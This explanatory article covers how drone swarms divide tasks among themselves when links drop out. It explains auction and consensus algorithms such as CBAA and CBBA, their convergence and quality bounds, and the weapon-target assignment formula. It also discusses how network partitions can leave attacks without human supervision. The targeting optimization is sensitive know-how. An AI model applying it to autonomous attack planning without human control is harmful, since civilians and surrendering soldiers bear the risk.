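# How drone swarms divide tasks and targets among themselves when communications are intermittent

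## What does it mean for a drone swarm to divide its own tasks?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate with one another to carry out a shared job. Task allocation is the process of deciding which aircraft does which part of that job. A human operator or a single computer can assign the tasks, but in a decentralized swarm the drones compute the division themselves, using what each one senses and the messages it receives. Civil swarms might divide up survey sites, or areas to search after an earthquake. Military swarms can do the same, but some of their tasks may be attacks on particular targets, in which case task allocation becomes target assignment.

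Experts disagree on what counts as a swarm. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) provisionally define it as several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively. Some experts accept two robots as a swarm and others want at least 40, but coordination matters more than size. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, the chipmaker Intel flew a light show of 1,218 drones, with an external computer commanding every drone. A spectator on the ground could not tell such a show from a swarm, but it may not be one if the drones only follow paths planned beforehand, unaware of their neighbours.

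At the other extreme, people fly each drone individually. Keeping a single Predator, a large US military drone, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people, according to one estimate cited by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli. Nobody could staff a hundred small drones that way. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 very small drones released from a military aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed because the drones set their own paths in flight, so the planners had to learn to specify a box of airspace instead.

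Swarms that divide their own tasks differ in how much people have delegated to them. In one arrangement, a human operator picks the target and authorizes the swarm as a whole to attack it, and the swarm then selects which drone will carry out the attack, for instance by distance and payload. In others, the operator delegates more. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that definitions of such weapons should single out swarming because it raises distinct legal and ethical concerns.

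### Four ways to command a swarm

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military robotics, gave the usual classification of the options in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), which orders them from most to least centralized.

Under *centralized control*, every drone reports to one planner, which assigns each drone its tasks individually. Air traffic control works similarly, with pilots flying the aircraft and the control centre handling all coordination. Under *hierarchical control*, the commander instructs a few leader drones, and each leader directs its own squad. The commander then doesn't need a link to every drone, but instructions take longer to reach them all as the squads grow.

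Scharre's third model is *coordination by consensus*, in which the drones converge on an answer by voting or by auction. In an auction to decide which of ten drones photographs a flood-damaged bridge, each drone announces a bid, a number for how well placed it is, and the best-placed drone goes. In *emergent coordination*, each drone reacts to what its neighbours do, as birds in a flock do, or to changes in the surroundings, as termites do when they build a mound, without any drone announcing anything.

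Scharre argues that a central planner can reach a good plan quickly but needs high bandwidth to collect the data and send out the orders. Consensus can work with less bandwidth, and emergent coordination needs no direct messages, but its behaviour is harder to predict. This scheme does not distinguish a reliable low-bandwidth link from one that sometimes drops out. An auction that copes well with low bandwidth may still go wrong when bids fail to arrive.

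A swarm also doesn't have to stick to one model. Scharre thought the best swarm would use bandwidth when it was available and decentralize when it wasn't. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) turns that idea into a design proposal in which robots follow a central planner in good conditions and switch to local coordination under stress. They can switch region by region, so that one cluster in a radio dead zone negotiates locally while the rest stay under central control.

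### The assignment problem

Take away the aircraft and task allocation is an old problem in mathematics. Suppose there are several drones and no more survey sites than drones. Sending drone i to site j costs cᵢⱼ, say the distance in kilometres. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if drone i goes to site j and 0 if it does not. The assignment problem is to choose the x's so as to

**minimize Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ**

where Σ means "add up over all". Two rules apply. Every site gets exactly one drone (Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for each j), and no drone takes more than one site (Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for each i).

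Sending each drone to the nearest site can make the swarm fly farther than necessary. Suppose there are two sites at kilometres 0 and 5 of a straight road, and two drones at kilometres 3 and 8. If the drone at kilometre 3 takes its nearest site, it flies 2 km and the other drone must fly 8 km, for a total of 10 km. If they swap sites, each flies 3 km, for a total of 6 km. The drone at kilometre 3 can't work this out without knowing where the other drone is, so even the easiest version of the problem requires communication.

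When there are more sites than drones, each drone needs a bundle, an ordered list of tasks, and the best allocation can be defined in several ways. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) scores allocations by both the length of the longest robot route and the team's total travel. Minimising the longest route helps the team finish early, while minimising total travel saves energy but can favour giving a cluster of neighbouring sites to one robot while others do little. *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), in which drones deliver medicine and food after a disaster, ranks plans first by the number of tasks reached before their deadlines and uses arrival times only to break ties.

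### When the tasks are attacks

Target assignment has its own textbook formula, under the name "weapon-target assignment". Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, long before drone swarms. In the version that Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, set out, the aim is to

**minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (qᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ**

The symbols mean the following.

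- i numbers the types of weapon and j the targets. An armed drone can be one type of weapon.
- Vⱼ is the value of target j, a number that expresses human priorities.
- qᵢⱼ is the probability that target j survives one weapon of type i. It equals 1 − pᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is the probability that the weapon destroys the target.
- xᵢⱼ is how many weapons of type i go to target j: zero or any whole number, as long as the total for each type stays within the supply Wᵢ.
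- Πᵢ means "multiply over all weapon types". The product is the chance that target j survives everything sent at it, on the assumption that each weapon succeeds or fails independently.

Multiplying Vⱼ by that chance gives the value expected to survive at target j, and Σⱼ adds this up over all targets.

The formula also fits a search for a lost hiker. Vⱼ becomes the probability that the hiker is in area j, and qᵢⱼ the chance that drone i misses the hiker when searching the right area. Suppose the hiker is in area A with probability 0.6 and in area B with probability 0.4, and each drone misses half the time. One drone over A cuts the chance of failure by 0.30. A second drone would cut it by another 0.15 over A but by 0.20 over B, so it should go to B. If it never received the message that the first drone went to A, it will value A at 0.30 and go there too.

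This dependence separates the problem from ordinary assignment, where the effort of reaching a site doesn't depend on which other drones are flying. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed Marginal Return* that existing auction methods typically assume task values are independent, which is no longer true once several weapons can go to one target. The difficulty disappears if each target receives exactly one shot, because the formula then becomes linear, much like that of the survey problem, as Norkin (2026) shows in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*.

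Two features of the formula matter for human control. First, it does not require that every target receive a weapon, so when weapons are scarce the calculation determines which targets escape attack as well as which drone goes where. Second, it includes only the factors written into it. Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced assignment algorithms minimize collateral damage, but the objective they optimize includes only the surviving value of the targets and the cost of the weapons, not harm to civilians.

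The number of possible assignments grows very fast. If each of twenty different weapons can go to any of twenty targets, there are 20²⁰ combinations, about 1 followed by 26 zeros. Clever methods skip most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, a result Ahuja and colleagues credit to Lloyd and Witsenhausen in 1986, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets, and their own handled 80 of each. Larger cases are usually solved with a heuristic, a shortcut that gives a good answer but doesn't guarantee the best one. One such heuristic is to send each further weapon wherever it removes the most value, as in the hiker example.

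Exact methods can now sometimes solve much larger problems. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a method that scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. The worst case remains hard, and a drone has to recompute the plan every few seconds on a small processor. The greater obstacle for a swarm is probably gathering the data, because an exact solver needs all the values and probabilities in one place, and a swarm in patchy contact may never assemble them.

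### What "intermittent" covers

Links between drones fail in several ways, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The mildest form of intermittent communication is random loss, in which each message has a fixed chance of being lost. Lott and Honary test loss rates from 5 to 70 percent. At 25 percent, a controller that sends one order to each of 20 drones has about a 0.3 percent chance of reaching all of them on the first attempt. Three attempts bring the chance of missing a given drone below 2 percent. But replies can be lost too, so a controller that receives no reply cannot tell whether the order or the reply was lost.

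Repeating a message helps much less when losses come in bursts. Lott and Honary model such losses with a link that alternates between a good state and a bad one. In one of their settings, the link still loses 25 percent of messages overall, but each bad period lasts nearly seven messages on average, so three attempts in quick succession all fail about 18 percent of the time. A central planner then receives nothing from some drones for a while, and its plan continues to assume that they are where they last reported.

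Delay is a separate problem that occurs even when every message arrives. Zhou and Hunt note that in surveys spread over kilometres, the round trip to a central planner can take longer than a drone has to avoid an obstacle or correct for a gust. The order then arrives out of date, however much capacity the channel has.

Communication range is often short. Liu and Zhang assume 250 metres for rescue drones over a disaster area. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) found that connections tended to fail at around 40 metres in a field trial with robots on planet-like terrain. Fading and interference can also cut a link between drones that have not moved. One drone may also hear another that cannot hear it, a possibility that *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) allows for by modelling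 each direction separately. A central controller has to stay within reach of every drone, directly or through relays, which restricts where the swarm can work.

When enough links fail together, the swarm partitions, meaning it splits into groups that cannot exchange messages, even by resending them. *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025) notes that a closing door can cause a partition among robots working indoors. The controller can then direct only its own group, and the others have no planner until a drone moves or the obstacle goes away.

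Decentralized swarms face all of this too, but each cut-off group can still allocate tasks among its own members. The risk is that two groups take the same task (a duplicate assignment), or that each leaves a task to the other and no drone does it (an orphaned task).

### Why an attack is not a survey task

In a survey, these errors do little harm. A duplicate assignment wastes some battery, and a later flight can cover a site left without a drone. Liu and Zhang's rescue drones leave a task if they arrive to find it finished or another drone already working on it. Nobody can undo an attack, so any information that would correct the error has to reach the drone before it strikes.

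The facts that make an attack lawful can also change within minutes. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians may walk into the area. A survey task remains valid after ten minutes without radio contact, but an authorization, the human decision that permits attacks within stated limits, can lose its basis while the drone holding it is out of contact.

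Two drones at one survey site usually mean that something went wrong, but a commander may deliberately send two to one target in case one fails. Only someone who knows the intended number can tell whether the second drone is a mistake. If the first drone succeeds, the second should turn back, but it can do so only if it sees the result or hears about it. The basic formula leaves this out because it assumes that all weapons are sent in a single stage. A dynamic version assesses the results of each stage before the next begins, so it relies on information that may not arrive if a link is broken.

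Debates about weapons usually describe the human role with one of three phrases. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. A human is *on the loop* when the system can attack without approval but a person supervises it and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets and no person can step in.

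A human's role in a swarm can differ from one decision to the next. A commander may be in the loop when targets are chosen but let the swarm decide which drone to send. The role can also change during a flight, because a supervisor on the loop needs a working link to stop the drones. If a network partition cuts off part of the swarm, the supervisor is out of the loop for those drones unless they wait for contact to return before attacking.

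## How can drones hold an auction without an auctioneer?

In an ordinary auction, one person hears every bid and announces the winner. A swarm that gives this job to one machine depends on the links to that machine. Instead, each drone can keep a winner table, a record of the best bid it knows of for each task and who made it. Neighbouring drones then compare tables until the tables match. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, built two algorithms on this idea. The consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA) gives each drone one task, and the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) gives each drone several. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls CBBA a cornerstone of decentralized task allocation.

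### Bertsekas's auction

Auction algorithms were used in computing before they were used to coordinate robots. In *The Auction Algorithm for Assignment and Other Network Flow Problems*, Bertsekas (1990) says he first proposed the algorithm in 1979 and designed it for parallel computers. It solves the assignment problem, which is to match n people with n objects, one each, so that the total benefit is as large as possible. The benefit of giving object j to person i is aᵢⱼ.

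Each object j has a price pⱼ, so its net value to person i is aᵢⱼ − pⱼ. Anyone who doesn't hold the object with the highest net value bids for it, takes it, and hands over the object they had before. The bid raises the price by

**γ = v − w + ε**

where v is the bidder's net value for the best object, w is the net value for the second best, and ε is a small positive number. The auction stops when nobody could gain more than ε by switching.

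Without ε, the auction can run forever. Suppose three people compete for two equally good objects, and a third object is worth nothing. Then v equals w, so the price never rises, and two people can keep taking the same object from each other. With ε, every bid raises the price, so eventually somebody is better off with the third object and the auction ends. The final total benefit is within nε of the best possible. If all the benefits are whole numbers and ε is below 1/n, the result is optimal.

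Suppose two drones must divide two survey sites, one each. Drone A scores sites 1 and 2 at 10 and 9, and drone B scores them at 9 and 1. The best plan sends A to site 2 and B to site 1, for a total of 18. Bertsekas's auction can start from the opposite assignment, with both prices at zero and ε at 0.25. Site 1 is worth 8 more to B than site 2, so B raises site 1's price by that difference plus ε, to 8.25, and takes it, which leaves A with site 2. At the new price, site 1 would bring A only 1.75, against 9 for site 2, so A makes no counterbid. The auction reaches the best total because B based its bid on how much worse its alternative was.

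An auction is difficult for a swarm because somebody has to keep track of the prices. In *Auction Algorithms*, Bertsekas notes that bidders can use prices that are out of date because of communication delays, and that he and a colleague proved this version valid. However, they tested it on a shared-memory machine, where all the processors can read one common record, and drones have no such record. The number of bidding rounds also tends to grow with the largest benefit divided by ε, and each round requires more radio messages in a swarm.

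### Robots that take turns as auctioneer

In market-based allocation, robots bid for tasks using their own estimates of each task's benefit and cost. *Market-based multirobot coordination*, a 2006 survey by Dias, Zlot and colleagues, reports that such methods had been used in settings from mapping and exploration to robot soccer.

Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, define the number a bid is based on as expected quality minus expected cost, or zero if the robot can't do the task. A robot that would map a building with quality 20 at cost 10 ranks equally with one that would map it with quality 15 at cost 5. The calculation can include any factors the designer chooses, as long as the result is a single number. They warn that leaving out a factor that matters to the mission can have "detrimental, if not catastrophic" effects.

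Gerkey and Matarić had already built MURDOCH, an auction for physical robots, which they describe in *Sold!* (2002). One machine acts as auctioneer and announces a task and the equipment it requires. Every free robot with that equipment computes a score and sends it in. After 1.5 seconds, the auctioneer picks the best score and gives the winner a time-limited contract, which it renews as long as the work progresses. If the winner stops acknowledging renewals, the auctioneer can offer the task to another robot, and the first one quits when its contract runs out.

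In one test, a robot that could see the goal auctioned off the jobs of pushing the left and right ends of a large box for three seconds at a time. When the experimenters shut off one of the two pushers, the other alternated between the two ends.

In MURDOCH, any machine can be the auctioneer for a given task, so the team as a whole doesn't depend on any one machine. But each task still has an auctioneer, and a robot that can't receive its messages can't bid. This problem didn't arise in these tests because every machine on the network could reach every other.

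For teams of up to about 200 robots, Gerkey and Matarić thought in 2004 that a central calculation using broadcast scores was probably the better choice. On a Pentium III, a desktop processor of the time, an exact method assigned 300 robots to 300 tasks in under a second. Computing power is therefore a weak reason to decentralize a small swarm. Intermittent communication is a stronger reason, because their advice assumes that the scores arrive.

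### CBAA, step by step

The idea of dropping the auctioneer goes back to Brunet's (2008) thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*. The vehicles in it agree on the assignment instead of on their picture of the situation, which matters when sensors disagree. Two drones may put a site at slightly different coordinates and so compute different scores for it, but they can still agree on whose announced bid is higher.

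CBAA repeats the following steps.

1. Each drone scores every task.
2. A drone without a task looks for tasks on which its score beats the best bid in its winner table. It picks the one with its highest score and enters its own name and bid there.
3. Neighbouring drones exchange winner tables.
4. For every task, each drone keeps the highest bid it has seen and the name that goes with it. A fixed rule, such as the lower serial number, breaks ties.
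5. A drone that finds another name against its task withdraws and returns to step 2.

Step 4 does the auctioneer's work. If yᵢⱼ is the best bid for task j in drone i's table, then after each exchange

**yᵢⱼ = the largest yₖⱼ among drone i and its neighbours k**

Mirzaei and Esposito (2014), in *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols*, call this max-consensus and point to uses outside robotics, such as dividing power generation on an electricity grid. A maximum is convenient because it doesn't depend on the order of the messages or on how many times a drone hears the same bid. Drones can also relay bids, so a third drone within range of A but not of B still learns B's bid from A's table.

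Here is CBAA on the two-drone example.

| Stage | Drone A's winner table | Drone B's winner table |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, after bidding | Site 1: A, 10. Site 2: empty | Site 1: B, 9. Site 2: empty |
| Round 1, after the exchange | Site 1: A, 10. Site 2: empty | Site 1: A, 10. Site 2: empty |
| Round 2, after bidding | Site 1: A, 10. Site 2: empty | Site 1: A, 10. Site 2: B, 1 |
| Round 2, after the exchange | Site 1: A, 10. Site 2: B, 1 | Site 1: A, 10. Site 2: B, 1 |

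Both drones first bid on site 1. After the exchange B finds a 10 against its 9 and withdraws. Its score can't beat the 10 on site 1 in the second round either, so it bids 1 on site 2, where nobody competes. Further exchanges change nothing. A goes to site 1 and B to site 2, for a total of 11. (With the link cut, both drones would fly to site 1.)

The drones reach agreement in two rounds, but their plan scores 7 points less than the best one. In CBAA a drone bids its score for a site, so B's bid of 9 for site 1 doesn't reflect that its only alternative is worth 1. A would lose only one point by moving to site 2, but neither drone can tell from its tables that swapping sites would raise the total.

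### From one task to a bundle

When there are more sites than drones, CBAA could assign one site to each drone as it becomes free. CBBA plans further ahead by letting each drone collect a bundle of tasks, up to a maximum length.

*Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Buckman, How and Choi, describes the records each drone keeps. A drone stores the best bids and who made them, along with two lists of its own tasks. The bundle lists the tasks in the order the drone bid on them, and the path lists them in the order it will fly to them. If a drone bids on a distant site and then on one along the way, it will visit the nearer site first.

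The drone builds its bundle greedily. For every task it doesn't yet have, it tries inserting the task at each position in its path and computes the marginal gain, which is how much the task would add to the score of the whole path. It discards tasks that have a better bid from another drone, adds the remaining task with the largest gain, and enters that gain in its table as its bid. Then it repeats the process with the longer path.

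Suppose each site is worth 20 points, minus one for every minute until the drone arrives. One site is three minutes east of the drone and another is four minutes west. The eastern site would earn 17 points and the western one 16, so the drone bids 17 on the eastern site. The western site is seven minutes from there, so the drone would reach it ten minutes after setting out, and it adds that site with a bid of 10.

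Now suppose another drone wins the eastern site with a bid of 18. The first drone can fly straight to the western site, which is again worth 16 to it. If it kept its old bid of 10, which assumed a stop at the eastern site first, a third drone could win the western site with a bid of 12, even though the first drone now has the better plan. In CBBA, a drone that loses a task therefore also releases every task it added after that one and calculates new bids for them. It can keep the tasks it added earlier, because it calculated those bids before the lost task was in its bundle.

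Because drones can release bids, the highest bid in a table may be one that its bidder has since dropped. CBBA drones therefore also record when they last received news of each other drone, directly or through others. When a drone receives a neighbour's table, it follows fixed rules to copy the neighbour's entry for each task, keep its own or blank it. If both drones claim the task, the higher bid wins. If they have different information about a third drone's bid, the receiver keeps the more recent. If each table lists the other drone as the winner, the receiver blanks its entry to reopen the task to bids, because otherwise no drone would do it.

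### Why the tables come to match

Choi and colleagues proved that both algorithms converge to a conflict-free assignment, where no two drones have the same task. For CBBA, the proof requires that a task never become more valuable to a drone because of other tasks already in its bundle. This condition is called diminishing marginal gain, and scores that meet it are called submodular. The arrival-time example meets this condition because a detour to the east can only make the drone arrive later in the west.

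Scoring by distance flown can break the condition. For example, one drone is at kilometre 0 of a straight road and another is at kilometre 9, with sites at kilometres 4 and 5. A drone scores 10 points for each site it visits, minus one point per kilometre flown. Either drone gains 6 points from its nearer site, and then 9 more from the other site, which is one kilometre further.

Each drone therefore bids 6 on its nearer site and 9 on the farther one, which is the other drone's nearer site. When they exchange tables, both lose the first task in their bundles to a bid of 9. Both must then release the second task, whose bid of 9 depended on the first. They start again, and if they bid and exchange tables in step, the same conflict recurs every third round indefinitely. In between, they reach a conflict-free plan in which each drone holds its nearer site, but both immediately abandon it because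 adding the second site seems to take so little extra effort.

Mirzaei and Esposito looked for this kind of problem with Alloy, a tool that searches small models of a system for cases that violate a stated property. Their model lets the user vary whether the scores are submodular and whether agents release items after being outbid. They found that under some combinations of such settings, the agents never reach a conflict-free result, even when they all follow the protocol.

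A common repair is to cap each new bid at the drone's previous bid. On the straight road, every bid then becomes 6, the tie-break gives both sites to one drone, and the auction stops at 15 points, which happens to be the best plan. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) adjusts, or "warps", bids in an auction between satellites because their observation schedules also lack strictly diminishing gains. But the adjusted bids no longer equal the real gains, so a proof of the plan's quality that relies on real gains no longer applies.

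With diminishing gains, the drones must eventually agree. The highest bid anywhere in the swarm is for the first task in its drone's bundle, because that drone's later bids are no higher. No other drone can beat the bid, so the drone never has to release the task. Each exchange of tables carries the bid one link further, and the task is settled once the bid has reached every drone. The highest bid on the remaining tasks is then safe and spreads in the same way.

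This also gives a limit on the time. The network diameter D is the number of links a message must cross between the two drones that are farthest apart in the network. Each task needs at most D rounds to settle, so the whole auction needs at most

**N × D rounds**

where N is the number of tasks the swarm can assign: all of them, or as many as fit in the bundles if there is less room. In the two-drone example N is 2 and D is 1, and the auction took the full two rounds. For ten drones sharing 20 sites the limit is 20 rounds if all the drones are in direct contact, and 180 if they are strung out in a line with each hearing only its neighbours. At half a second per round, that is 10 seconds or a minute and a half.

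The tasks settle in the same order as if a central planner repeatedly assigned the drone and task with the largest gain. Buckman and colleagues state that CBBA arrives at the same result as such a planner. The two-drone example therefore falls 7 points short because the method is greedy, and an auctioneer using the same rule would not recover those points.

All of this assumes a fixed list of tasks. If a new site turns up after the drones have agreed, they can keep their bundles and bid only on the new site. This takes about D rounds, but the site may go to a poorly placed drone because the best-placed one has a full bundle. The drones can also start over, which takes up to N × D rounds. Buckman and colleagues propose that each drone release only the last few tasks in its bundle. If the drones released random tasks instead, their bids would no longer diminish and they might never agree.

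### Why the total is at least half the best

The second guarantee concerns quality. With diminishing gains, the auction's total score is at least 50 percent of the best possible total.

For one task per drone, the bound predates CBAA; Gerkey and Matarić credit it to Avis in 1983. Each time the auction pairs a drone with a site, it rules out at most two pairings from the best plan, the one with that drone and the one with that site. Neither can score more than the chosen pairing, because the auction always takes the highest-scoring pairing still available. The best total is therefore at most twice the auction's. In the example, pairing A with site 1 for 10 points rules out two pairings worth 9 each.

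A similar argument works for bundles as long as the drones have spare capacity and an extra task never lowers a drone's total. Suppose each drone keeps the bundle it won and also gets the tasks the best plan would have assigned to it. Because gains diminish, each added task adds no more than it would have added to that drone when the auction assigned the task, and the auction chose the drone with the largest gain at that moment. The additions together can't exceed the auction's total, so the best plan is worth at most twice as much.

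The bound can't be improved. If both 9s in the example rise to 9.99 and the 1 drops to 0, the auction collects 10 of a possible 19.98 points, just over half. Mirzaei and Esposito cite a higher bound, 1 − 1/e or about 63 percent, from work on placing virtual networks on physical machines. That bound can't hold for consensus auctions in general, because the auction in the original example collects only 11 of 18 points, or 61 percent.

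The guarantee doesn't measure how far typical results fall below the best. Gerkey and Matarić wrote that greedy assignment seemed to work extremely well on real robot problems, but they called the evidence anecdotal. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) specifies that the guarantee covers only totals that are sums of the drones' scores, so the last drone may still take more than twice the shortest possible time to finish. Basic CBBA also scores each drone's path separately, which doesn't suit problems like the search for the lost hiker, where one drone's choice changes the value of another's.

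### What an unreliable network breaks

*Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) restates the conditions for convergence. The gain from each added task must diminish, the network must be static and connected, and the drones must run the consensus step in unison. The first condition depends on the scoring formula, so radio faults cannot affect it. Intermittent links violate the conditions on the network.

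When the network splits into disconnected groups, D has no finite value, so the limit of N × D rounds doesn't apply to the swarm as a whole. The proof still holds within each group, but it doesn't rule out duplicate assignments across groups.

Random message loss is less serious, at least for CBAA. If the drones resend their whole tables every round, a lost bid arrives a little later. As long as the scores stay fixed, the best bid on a site can only rise, so the tables end up the same as they would have without losses, provided every link works occasionally. However, there is no longer a guaranteed limit on how long the drones take to agree. CBBA is more fragile because drones must also hear when a task is released, and a drone that misses this message will keep treating a free task as taken.

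Sending less data can make each lost message matter more. In the version of CBAA that Lott and Honary tested, robots transmit only the entries that have changed, so the next message doesn't automatically repeat a lost one. Other versions cut the number of messages or relax the need for robots to act in unison. The event-driven version reportedly needs 52 percent less communication, but its convergence proof still assumes a static, connected network.

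The drones also need to know when to stop. No drone can see the other drones' tables, so none can check that they all match. According to *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations*, the original CBBA has each drone continue until it has received no new messages for a set number of rounds. The satellites in that work couldn't wait that long before their next planning period. The rule has a worse flaw for a drone with a failing radio, because the drone can't tell whether messages have stopped because the auction has finished or because its link has broken.

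## Which other allocation methods exist, and what does each need from the network?

CBBA drones bid and compare winner tables in rounds, and its convergence proof requires them to synchronize these rounds. Synchronization takes extra messages and waiting time, which makes it hard to manage over a poor link. Other methods drop the rounds, send fewer messages or replace the auction, but each still depends on certain messages getting through.

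### Auctions without rounds

Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) explain in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* why they gave up on synchronizing CBBA. With a common clock, long rounds left drones idle, and short rounds shut out drones that weren't ready, as if their links had dropped. The team also considered making every drone wait until it had heard from all the others, but rejected this as "non-robust" because it was unclear how it could cope with dropped connections.

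Asynchronous CBBA (ACBBA) lets each drone bid and process messages on its own schedule. Every entry in a drone's winner table carries the time of the bid, so the drone can tell an old bid from a new one even when messages arrive out of order. Suppose drone A's table lists A as the winner of a site, and a message arrives in which drone B claims the same site. If B's bid is higher, A adopts it and passes it on. If B's bid is lower, A puts the current time on its own bid and broadcasts it again to confirm that it still stands. If A's table lists B as the winner while B's table lists A, A blanks its entry and forwards the message so that other drones can help resolve the conflict. Some of the rules compare bid times from different drones, so the drones' clocks must roughly agree.

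In one test, eight drones exchanged 956 messages to divide 35 tasks, and sent nearly all of those messages in the first tenth of a second. When a new task appeared every 0.2 seconds, the drones needed about 50 messages to assign each one. When a new task appeared every 0.05 seconds, the drones were almost always exchanging messages, although most drones' plans had stopped changing.

Each ACBBA drone therefore decides for itself that its plan is settled once it has gone long enough without relevant news. Johnson and colleagues found that the necessary wait barely depended on the number of drones or tasks, so a designer can measure it in advance. They caution that it may change with the quality of the communications. As with CBBA's stopping rule, a drone using this one can mistake an outage for agreement.

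Slow processors can stall missions even when every message arrives. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated four robots with 50 tasks, most of which appeared during the mission. Every message arrived with a 40-millisecond delay. All 750 ACBBA missions finished when the simulation treated computation as instantaneous, but 59 stopped making progress when it included computing time measured on an embedded computer.

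### Sending only what has changed

A CBBA drone broadcasts its table every round, even if nothing in it has changed. In *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication*, a drone broadcasts only when a bid or winner in its table has changed since the previous round. A new bid still spreads through the swarm because it changes the table of every neighbour that receives it, and those neighbours then broadcast too. In simulations with 5 to 50 drones that each took one task, this reduced communication by up to 52 percent. The largest reduction was 48 percent with two tasks per drone, 45 percent with three and 40 percent with bundles of four to eight.

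A neighbour that misses the broadcast cannot relay it, and the sender does not broadcast again unless its table changes. The paper leaves packet loss to future work.

In *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, robots negotiate when they have a new plan, when a bid changes markedly, or when they could clearly outbid a task's current winner. As a safeguard, a timer starts a negotiation if none of this happens for a while, which gives a lost bid another chance. The timer runs faster when a robot keeps losing tasks to others.

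Over 50 simulated rescue missions with 20 robots, this event-triggered method used 27,853 messages, against 271,415 for a CBBA baseline, and rescued 46 percent more victims. However, unlike the baseline, its robots also ran a behaviour tree, a ranked set of rules for carrying out tasks and recovering from failures. A version of CBBA that had a similar behaviour tree but negotiated at fixed intervals rescued about as many victims and used 81,153 messages. The behaviour tree therefore seems to explain the extra rescues, while the event triggers seem to have cut messages by about two-thirds. Sending fewer messages also meant fewer rescues when work was plentiful. With 500 victims waiting at a time, the CBBA baseline rescued 23 percent more than the event-triggered robots, though it sent about 34 times as many messages.

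### Ranking tasks by what they add to a route

Performance Impact (PI) compares tasks by their significance, which is the distance a task adds to the route of the drone that holds it. The drone with the lowest significance for a task keeps it.

Suppose a drone at kilometre 0 of a straight road plans to visit sites at kilometres 4 and 10. The far site has a significance of 6, because the drone would fly 6 km less without it. The near site has a significance of 0, because it is on the way. A second drone at kilometre 5 takes over the far site, because the 5 km it would fly to get there is less than 6. It doesn't take the near site, because the 1 km it would fly to get there is more than 0.

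The first drone now has only the near site, whose significance rises to 4. The second drone can visit that site before the far one by flying an extra 2 km, so it takes the near site as well. The total distance falls from 10 km to 7 km. If the message with the new significance had not arrived, the second drone would still have had the old value of 0, and the total would have stayed at 9 km.

PI drones therefore must send updated significances as well as claims. When a PI drone loses a task, it keeps the rest of its route and recalculates, while a CBBA drone also releases everything it added after the lost task. Even so, a PI plan doesn't always settle. In Lott and Honary's benchmark, with four robots, ten sites and perfect links, PI produced a complete plan in 97 of 100 trials, but the plan stopped changing in only 70.

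### Predicting the neighbours' plans

In hybrid information and plan consensus (HIPC), each drone uses the latest reported positions of its neighbours to compute a plan for the whole group, then keeps only its own part. If neighbours start from the same reports, they arrive at the same plan and rarely claim each other's tasks, so they need fewer messages to resolve conflicts.

Position reports can be out of date, so the drones also announce their routes, and each drone compares these with the routes it predicted. If a neighbour's routes repeatedly differ from the predictions, the drone leaves that neighbour out of its predictions for a while but still respects the neighbour's claimed tasks. HIPC can therefore tolerate some bad position data, provided that the route announcements arrive.

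### Solving the same problem on every drone

The Hungarian method finds a one-to-one assignment of drones to sites with the lowest possible total cost. It gives every drone and every site a number, so that a drone's number plus a site's number never exceeds the cost of sending that drone to that site. The sum of all the numbers is therefore a lower limit on the total cost of any complete assignment. The method adjusts the numbers until it can match every drone with a site using only pairs whose numbers add up to exactly their cost. The total cost of that assignment equals the lower limit, so no other assignment has a lower total cost.

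In the earlier example, the drones are at kilometres 3 and 8 and the sites are at kilometres 0 and 5. The numbers 2 and 3 for the drones and 1 and 0 for the sites meet the condition and add up to 6. The plan that sends each drone 3 km also totals 6 km, so it must be the best plan.

In the simplest distributed version, every drone collects all the positions and solves the whole problem itself. The drones don't send bids or assignments, because the same data and procedure give each of them the same answer. Lott and Honary tested a version that includes several copies of each robot in the calculation so that one robot can receive several sites. It used fewer messages per step of movement than the other five methods in their benchmark.

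This version depends entirely on the drones having matching data. Suppose the drone at kilometre 3 has an old report that puts the other drone at kilometre 1. It expects the other drone to take the site at kilometre 0, so it flies to kilometre 5 itself. The other drone is really at kilometre 8 and also flies to kilometre 5, which leaves the site at kilometre 0 uncovered. Because the drones don't announce their choices, neither would be alerted to the conflict.

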